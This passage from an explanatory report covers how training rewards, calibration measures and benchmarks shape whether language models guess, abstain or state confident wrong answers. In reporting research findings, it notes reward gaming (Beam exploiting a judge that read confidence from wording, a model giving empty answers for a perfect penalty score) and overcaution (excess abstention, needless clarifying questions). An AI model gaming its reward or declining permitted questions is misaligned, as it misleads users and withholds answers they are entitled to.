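The evidence on training is strong, because researchers can train copies of one model with different rewards. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested the trained copies on Natural Questions.

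| Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |

In this setting, rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention, while penalising errors raised it to more than half. The first reward didn't increase wrong answers, because the model got much better at producing right ones. In a similar experiment in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), abstention again fell almost to zero, but wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3% on average over four sets of questions. A reward that treats abstentions and errors alike seems to remove abstention reliably, but its effect on the number of errors depends on how much the model learns during training.

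Training with penalties can also leave a model with fewer right answers than the original, as happened with the third model in the table. Gao and colleagues explain that early in training, many questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so the easiest way for the model to raise its reward is to abstain. It can end up abstaining on everything before it has learned to recall more. Their method rewards abstention only on questions where all of the model's several attempts failed, and it starts with a stage that mainly rewards right answers. The resulting model got 42.7% of questions right and 16.7% wrong, and abstained on 40.6%. It gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the original.

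Mohamadi and colleagues found that the size of the penalty in training also matters. On difficult mathematics problems, raising it from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstention from almost nothing to 34%. But when they trained one model on a range of penalties, with each penalty stated in the prompt, it responded only weakly to the stated number. Training a model to a fixed level of caution appears much easier than training it to follow whatever threshold the prompt sets.

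Models also don't always do what would maximise their reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training in which a model got full marks either for a right answer or for saying it was unsure. This reverses the incentive created by accuracy scoring, since abstaining can never score worse than answering, and a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. Yet after this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of PopQA questions. The researchers explain that by keeping the answers it was confident about, the model could raise its reward with the least change to its behaviour. So we can't tell how much a particular model will guess from a proof that guessing is the best strategy.

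The evidence that benchmark scores lead developers to keep models that guess is much weaker. Kalai and colleagues show that a developer who adopted their double check would have to report lower accuracy, which is a real disincentive, but they don't show that any developer rejected such a technique for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which is more cautious than o4-mini, even though it scored lower on SimpleQA accuracy. Accuracy scores probably put some pressure on developers, but not enough to prevent that release.

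## Do accurate models know how likely they are to be right?

A rule such as "answer only if you are at least 75% likely to be right" is useful only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the model can do this. In recent tests, some pairs of models got almost the same share of questions right, but one model's stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy while the other's was far too high.

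### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt requesting a percentage chance that the answer is right. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is just more generated text, and it can depend on the wording of the request.

A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True" as the next token. Companies often don't give outsiders access to these probabilities.

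The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. This takes far more computation, and it can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time, as the small model in Tran's trivia experiment often did.

### Three models and ten questions

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
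|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0.05 | 0.205 |
| Y | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| Z | 100% on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 |

To find the expected calibration error, a tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For model X, this is

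5/10 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.05

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For model X, it is

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.205

Lower is better on both measures, but a different model scores best on each. Y has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. The same was true of the version of System A that stated 60% every time.

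The Brier score favours X because of how it treats uncertainty. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term is zero only when the model's stated probability equals the true one, so exaggerating can't improve the expected score. (Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule.) The second term is smallest when p is close to 0 or 1, so the score also rewards a model for separating answers that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong.

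A third measure, AUROC, reflects only this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. X scores 0.71, while Y and Z score 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Real models can look well calibrated in the way Y does. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward for right answers only. The trained model stated 85% to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. It got 91% right on CommonsenseQA, a fairly easy multiple-choice test, so its calibration error there was only 0.09. But its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, where it got 12% right, similarly high confidence led to a calibration error of 0.88.

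### Early results

The first results for language models were poor. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) concluded that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave their answers did not match how often those answers were right.

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also did fairly well at judging whether their own answers were true. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer, before proposing one, could partly do this on new kinds of task, but their predictions were less well calibrated there.

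The 2024 SimpleQA paper measured models' confidence in two ways. The first was to ask models to state their confidence as a percentage. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their chances. The second was to ask each question 100 times and count how often the most common answer appeared. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched how often those answers were right. So how often a model repeats an answer can indicate how likely the answer is to be right, even when the model's stated percentage is too high.

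### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested stated confidence in 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private. A quarter were about particular words in well-known books, and another quarter were about facts the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The rest covered spatial reasoning and precise arithmetic.

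The last column of this table, which isn't from the study, gives the Brier score each answerer would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer.

| Answerer | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
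| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but five less accurate models had lower calibration error. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score despite getting more questions right, because Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The clearest contrast is between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had almost identical accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was twice as large. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done just as well by stating 69% confidence every time.

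The human volunteer had the lowest calibration error of all. But this was one person, with internet access and a minute per question, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

Five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than 0.1875, which is what a random guesser would get by stating 25% on every question (0.25 × 0.75). This baseline is a strange one for models that are right more than half the time, because a perfectly calibrated model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, which is also worse. Of the five models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than they would have by stating the same confidence on every question, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about the same, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

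### Harder questions, more overconfidence

Calibration looks far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists each model's accuracy and calibration error. This calibration error is similar to the expected calibration error, but it squares the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. When the test came out in early 2025, models typically answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points.

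Later models have improved on both measures, though unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.4% right with a calibration error of 51 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro got 44.3% with an error of 38. Another model on the leaderboard got 46.5% with an error of 20. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best-calibrated models on ConfidenceBench, had an error of 46 on this benchmark. The two benchmarks use different formulas for calibration error, but the difference is too small to explain that gap.

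This is partly because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some of the answer key may also be wrong, which would make a rightly confident model look overconfident. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on science trivia. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The likely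 explanation is that confidence falls by less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models also had to state the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true probability from official US life tables. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within one year, while the true figure was 9.6%.

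This test also separates accuracy from calibration unusually well. Across all the questions, Claude Haiku 3's guesses had a 53.0% chance of being close enough and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a 53.8% chance, but Claude's average stated confidence was 79.8%, compared with 53.4% for Gemini.

Newer models can still be very overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, it estimated its chance of success at 62%, but it resolved 10% of them. Resolving any is a remarkable achievement, but a mathematician couldn't have used the model's confidence to predict how many it would resolve.

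OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions because its models got them wrong, so overconfidence on SimpleQA doesn't show that a model is overconfident on ordinary questions. Good calibration on an easy quiz also doesn't show that a model's confidence will fall far enough when the questions get harder.

### From TriviaQA to Natural Questions

Developers can adjust a model's confidence using old questions with known answers, as IBM did with Watson, but the adjustment may not work well on new questions. Moon's adjustment, fitted on TriviaQA, worked badly on PopQA.

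Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this kind of transfer with Qwen3-14B, an open model. After it answered a question, they used the true-or-false check to get a raw confidence score. They then converted the score into a probability with a formula fitted to 500 TriviaQA questions. Written with z for the raw score, the formula is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

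where the fitting sets the numbers α and β. They also trained a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers to TriviaQA questions, which the researchers had marked right or wrong, and adjusted its scores in the same way. Finally, they applied both methods, unchanged, to the shorter version of Natural Questions.

If the probabilities are well calibrated, answers above a 65% threshold should be right at least 65% of the time. The actual precision was:

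| Method and threshold | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false check, 65% | 77.0% | 36.8% |
| Trained checker, 65% | 83.8% | 54.3% |
| Trained checker, 85% | 88.7% | 66.2% |

Both methods met the threshold on TriviaQA but fell far short of it on Natural Questions. There, even with the better method, a user who asked for answers at least 85% likely to be right would have got right answers only two thirds of the time.

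The trained checker's ranking of answers held up better than its probabilities. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on TriviaQA to 0.79 on Natural Questions, so it was still fairly good at giving right answers higher scores than wrong ones. Its main problem was that answers with scores that meant "probably right" on TriviaQA were right closer to half the time on the new questions. A developer with some marked examples of the new questions could probably fix much of this by refitting the formula.

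The precision figures are probably too low, because a program marked answers as wrong if they didn't match the key. The researchers reviewed 150 responses and found 40 that the program had wrongly rejected, split about evenly between the two sets. The Natural Questions figures also come from a small sample, since the checker let through only about 21 of 500 answers per run at the 85% threshold. Even after the marking was partly corrected, there was no clear benefit over abstaining on every question.

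Both sets contain short factual questions in English, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer. Changing the language can also cause problems. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports that every method it tested was weak at separating true statements from false ones in languages with less training text. Good calibration is of limited use in those languages, for the same reason that it is of limited use in model Y.

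### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to state better probabilities. Damani and colleagues did this by subtracting the squared error in the model's confidence from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = r − (q − r)²

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% scores −0.01.

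It might seem that a model could exploit this by giving answers that it knows are wrong with zero confidence. But if p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals the probability p that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward for right answers is essential. A model trained on the confidence penalty alone fell to zero accuracy, because empty or trivial answers with zero confidence got a perfect score.

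They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on other questions too. The expected calibration errors were:

| Test | Before training | Reward for right answers only | Reward with confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
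| HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with the penalty (62.1%) as with the ordinary reward (63.0%). AUROC also improved on TriviaQA, from 0.50 with the ordinary reward to 0.73 with the penalty.

The penalty worked less well on the other two tests. On SimpleQA, the model was much less overconfident than before, but still clearly overconfident. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model trained with the ordinary reward gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, while the one trained with the penalty gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the penalty more than tripled the calibration error, mostly by making the model underconfident, but AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73, so the model's confidence became more useful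 for finding mistakes.

The method also helped less with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36 with the ordinary reward and 0.23 with the penalty. These are all small models, so the results show that this kind of training can work, but not how much it would improve the largest ones. Researchers are still developing the approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a similar reward but also draws on confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

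Better calibration on familiar questions may also make the remaining errors more dangerous. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains models to state their confidence on factual questions. It warns that people may trust such a model more, and so be misled more badly when its confidence is wrong on an unfamiliar kind of question.

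## Do accurate models decline when they should?

Few people ask a chatbot how likely its answer is to be right. They rely on the model to decline when that chance is too low, so a good confidence estimate helps them little unless the model acts on it. Researchers have tested whether models decline when they should on two very different kinds of question, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on the other.

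### What nobody can answer, and what this model can't

Suppose someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Nobody can answer that, however much they know about medicine, so a good reply asks for the weight. By contrast, the SimpleQA question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 has an answer, and a model should decline to give one only if it is unlikely to recall the name.

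Testers can put "decline" in the answer key for a question nobody can answer, as in SQuAD 2.0. They can't do this for a question that has an answer, because whether a model should decline depends on what that model knows, which changes as it learns more. For these questions, testers can only measure how many a model answers and how often those answers are right.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also separates both cases from safety refusals. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may have memorised the recipe. If testers counted that refusal as an "I don't know", a model with strict safety rules would look more aware of its own ignorance than it is.

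### AA-Omniscience and its three measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known current test of whether models decline questions they can't answer. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health, business and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and an automated process revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. To answer one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). The questions are still trivia-style in format, although Jackson and colleagues contrast their subjects with "trivia style" knowledge because they chose fields that matter to the economy.

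Models take the test without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct (such as "25" for the coal question), incorrect or not attempted. The test reports accuracy and the net score, both of which count a partially correct answer as zero, along with a third measure:

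hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy.

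### GPT-5.5 in spring 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how much these measures can differ. In April 2026, it had an accuracy of 57%, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called its highest ever. Its net score was 20, so it got 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions wrong, and it declined the remaining 6% or got them partially right. Its hallucination rate was therefore 37 / (37 + 6), or 86%, as The Decoder also reported.

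When GPT-5.5 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time. Of all the answers it gave, about 39% were wrong (37 out of 94, ignoring partial answers).

Two less accurate models had better net scores, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. The Decoder gives their hallucination rates, and the rest follows from the definitions. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of wrong answers is h × (1 − a), so

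net score / 100 = a − h × (1 − a), which rearranges to a = (net score / 100 + h) / (1 + h)

The results per 100 questions, rounded, are:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 gave about 2 more right answers than Gemini and about 15 more wrong ones. Someone choosing between them by accuracy alone would still have picked GPT-5.5.

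Net scores have risen a lot since then, but models still differ widely in how often they guess. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that at the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on the new version, at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of around 69%. Carbon's rate was 11%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest, at 4%.

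By the same calculation as before, Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so about 93% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 76% of Fable's. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Fable would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were about half a point or less.

Accuracy still helps, because the net score also rewards right answers, and the most accurate model came third. According to Artificial Analysis, most of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 came from recalling more facts, with only a modest improvement in hallucination. A model can therefore move up the net-score table without getting much better at declining when it should.

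(Memorised questions don't seem to explain the results. Artificial Analysis published 10% of the original questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of the new version differed by only 0.2 points on average.)

### How the hallucination rate can mislead

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, came close to doing this. In September 2026, it had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, at 1%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had given it a net score of −1 in May and explained that the model declined most questions. If both figures describe the same setup, it got at most about 1% of the questions right.

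Its larger relative MiniCPM5-2B is more troubling because it answers some questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, with a hallucination rate of 22%. That rate is far lower than Fable's 69%, yet more than two thirds of the answers it gave were wrong. Someone who believed every answer from both models would be much better off with Fable.

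The rate can also go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, so its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined. It now gets 60 right, still gets 30 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 30/40, or 75%.

Even a model that always made the right choice between answering and declining could have the worst possible hallucination rate. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each question and estimates that chance correctly. Under the net score, it should answer whenever its chance is above 50%, so it should answer everything. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 80 right and 20 wrong, for an excellent net score of 60 and a hallucination rate of 100%.

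The hallucination rate is therefore most informative for models with similar accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were within about 2 points of each other in accuracy, so the gap between their hallucination rates, 86% and 50%, shows that GPT-5.5 guessed much more. We learn very little from comparing Fable with MiniCPM5-2B on this measure.

### AbstentionBench

For questions that nobody can answer, the broadest test is by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They combined 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that a model should decline, and sorted these into six groups:

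- questions with no known answer
- questions with false premises
- questions that depend on a personal viewpoint
- questions whose background information leaves out something essential
- questions where it is unclear what the user means
- questions about recent events, where the model's training data may be out of date

The last group is an exception, since someone with today's news could answer those questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also made new questions by removing essential information from mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as abstaining if it asked for clarification, pointed out the problem or expressed uncertainty. They mainly measured the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

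The results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Size made almost no difference on average among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions about events after their training.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented information missing from the question. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts, but the final answer was still definite. Allowing more reasoning usually increased accuracy but reduced abstention further.

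As Ravikumar points out, the 24% is an average over only two pairs of models. All the models in the study also date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models would score. The automatic judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time, which adds some noise. But the pattern has held up in later work. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable, but their responses often don't indicate when it isn't. This suggests at least part of the failure comes from the decision to answer, which training might fix.

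### Epistemic honesty

A newer study deliberately used questions that should be beyond the models it tested. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, define epistemic honesty as making claims only as strongly as one's evidence justifies. They wrote 3,000 questions in four equal groups: invented people, places and things; events after the model's training; very obscure facts; and documents with the answer blacked out. They then tested 14 models without search or extended reasoning, and combined three measures into one score:

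score = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration

Restraint is the share of responses in which the model declined or hedged. Avoidance is the share that contain no unqualified falsehood. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error on the unhedged answers. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, and Claude models took the top four places.

Poor reading doesn't explain why some models scored low. The researchers restored the missing answers in 259 of the blacked-out documents and asked the models again. The models got 99.2% of these right overall, and none made more than five mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right but came twelfth on epistemic honesty, with a score of 0.41. However, this check was too easy to show whether models that know more facts are better at declining. Testing that would require giving the same models a hard knowledge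 test under the same conditions.

The check also showed that the models declined selectively. In 95.8% of the pairs, they declined or hedged when the answer was missing and gave the answer when it was present.

Admitting ignorance and detecting a gap in a document also seem to be partly separate skills. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on questions about invented things and first on questions about blacked-out documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things and eleventh on documents. With only 14 models, this is weak evidence of a general pattern. Still, a company whose chatbot answers from retrieved documents would be unwise to rely on a closed-book test to measure whether the chatbot detects that an answer is missing from them.

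The exact scores are not fully reliable. A program sorted the responses into types, and two people checked 560 of them and found that it had understated restraint by about 14 percentage points. It understated restraint less for Claude models than for others, but the same four Claude models still ranked highest when Şenol and colleagues used the human labels. The scoring formula also strongly favours caution, because the test contains few questions that a model should answer. A model that declined or hedged on nearly every question would score at least about 0.75, higher than ten of the 14 models.

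### Training a model to decline

Developers can train a model to decline more often. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this with Beam, a large open-weight model it announced in October 2026. In part of its training, a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. On average, the model therefore scored better by declining when its chance of being right was below 50%, the same threshold as under the net score.

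The reward could not work alone, because Beam rarely declined at first and this kind of training can reinforce only behaviour that already occurs. Reflection therefore began by training Beam on examples, two thirds of which were abstentions. The abstentions came from questions on which an earlier version of Beam had produced only wrong answers and abstentions over repeated attempts. For the main stage, the team sampled 16 responses to each question and discarded any question where all 16 earned the same reward, because the method relies on differences in reward between responses to the same question.

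Reflection first tried a five-level reward that scored confident correct answers higher than hedged correct ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. The final reward counted a hedged answer as an abstention.

As training went on, Beam gave fewer wrong answers, and its accuracy stayed about the same on questions it had usually got right before. It also became less prone to the problem that Kirichenko and colleagues found with longer reasoning. Of the test questions that Beam declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort before this training and 12% afterwards.

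Reflection notes that the training changes when Beam answers and teaches it no new facts. Beam's net score on the public AA-Omniscience questions was only 10.8, well below the 22.6 of a rival open model, GLM 5.3. (The same report shows again how little accuracy reveals about guessing. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both score 44.5% on SimpleQA Verified, but DeepSeek's net score is 6.6.)

A fixed reward also sets a fixed confidence threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that developers who train with one fixed penalty generally have to retrain the model, or switch to another, when errors become more or less harmful. It proposes training a model to follow a stated confidence target, and reports fine-grained control with little loss of general ability. That would improve on the models described earlier, which mostly ignored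 stated thresholds.

### The cost of declining too often

The net score gives zero for declining, as if it cost the user nothing. In practice the user has to look the answer up or go without. Suppose declining costs k points and a wrong answer costs L. A model with a chance c of being right should then answer when

c − (1 − c) × L > −k, which rearranges to c > (L − k) / (1 + L)

With L = 1 and no penalty for declining, the threshold is 50%. With a penalty of 0.2 points for declining, the threshold falls to 40%. A model that still used 50% would then withhold answers its users would rather have.

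Training can easily make a model decline too often. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier, a model gave fewer right answers after training with a penalty for errors than it had before. The size of the reward matters, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers substantially without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

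Caution learned in some tasks can also carry over to situations that don't need it. Some of Beam's other training tasks required it to ask users for missing information, and it then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection had to add penalties for needless follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering.

To detect a model that declines too often, a test needs questions that the model should answer. AbstentionBench includes some, and the models it tested seldom declined them, so in 2025 declining too little was the bigger problem. Beam's developers report accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately because a single score can hide whether a model declines too often or too rarely.

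### Long answers

Declining makes sense for a question with one short answer, because a model that can't recall the answer has nothing useful to say. A model asked for a scientist's biography, however, may be sure of her field and main discovery but unsure of the year she changed universities. If it can only answer in full or decline, it must either include a doubtful date or withhold everything.

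*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss from this choice on five tests of long answers. Its score is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of an answer's claims that a web search supports, and the number of supported claims divided by the number expected, capped at 1. If a good biography should contain 10 supported claims, and a model makes 10 claims of which 8 are supported, it scores 0.8. Leaving out the two unsupported claims would raise its score to 0.89, while declining to answer would reduce it to 0.

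Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to abstain cut its average score from 65.6 to 30.2 out of 100. Luo and colleagues had more success by having the model label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable. The model then writes a final answer that relies on the reliable steps and drops or tones down the rest. This raised the average to 69.1, and further training with a larger model as the teacher raised it to 70.6.

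Abstaining scores low partly because a refusal gets zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. The refusal would be much better for a user who would act on the false claims. The comparison between the original and filtered answers doesn't have this problem, and the filtered answers scored higher on average for every model in the main results. They were also much shorter, by 56% to 63% for the three Qwen models. Supported claims beyond the expected number don't raise the score, so the method may have removed some true and useful claims without lowering the score.

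## How well do trivia scores predict answers to real questions?

Some of the questions people type into Google would fit in a quiz. The closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses questions that interest many users, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). But Google kept only questions with a single short answer that doesn't change, so the test doesn't show how common such questions are among all searches.

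A study of Google searches by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, gives a better idea. For 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran each one, which came to 55,393 searches, including repeats. Three quarters had three words or fewer, and only 4,198 (7.6%) began with a question word. These questions began as follows:

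| First word | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Who, when, where, which | 1,878 | 45% |
| Is, did, has and other openings for yes/no questions | 983 | 23% |
| How, why | 674 | 16% |
| What | 663 | 16% |

Perhaps half of the questions looked like trivia, since questions in the first row usually have short answers, as do some that begin with "what". Far fewer would have qualified for SimpleQA, because its answers must never change. About half of the searches were about sport, and many of the "where" and "when" questions were probably about where to watch a match or when it started.

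Trending searches overstate people's interest in current events, but Natural Questions, an older set of searches, gives a similar estimate. 36% of its queries had a short or yes/no answer. So between a third and a half of the questions people ask a search engine may resemble trivia. The share is probably lower for chatbots, since people also ask them for advice and help with writing.

### How real questions differ from trivia

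Real questions are often ambiguous. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked the UK government's chatbot 26,000 questions in two public trials, on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. Some phrased their questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and in some cases they got no answer. The developers then let it ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. On SimpleQA, a reply that asked for clarification would earn no credit.

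Other questions contain a false assumption. *Can you trust AI?*, by the UK consumer organisation Which?, includes a test question that assumes a person can put £25,000 a year into an ISA (a tax-free savings account), when the limit is £20,000. A reply that gave sensible investment advice but didn't correct the figure could lead the saver to break the limit.

Many questions have answers that depend on when and where someone asks, and SimpleQA excludes such questions. The German broadcaster DW reports that an AI assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

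Many questions also have no short answer. Someone whose flight is cancelled needs to know which conditions apply to them. Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot told passengers they were always entitled to a full refund, which leaves out the exceptions. Other answers leave out warnings. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of Google's AI-written answers about pregnancy and baby care, in which the vast majority left out basic medical safeguards. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so checking for false statements would not reveal the omission.

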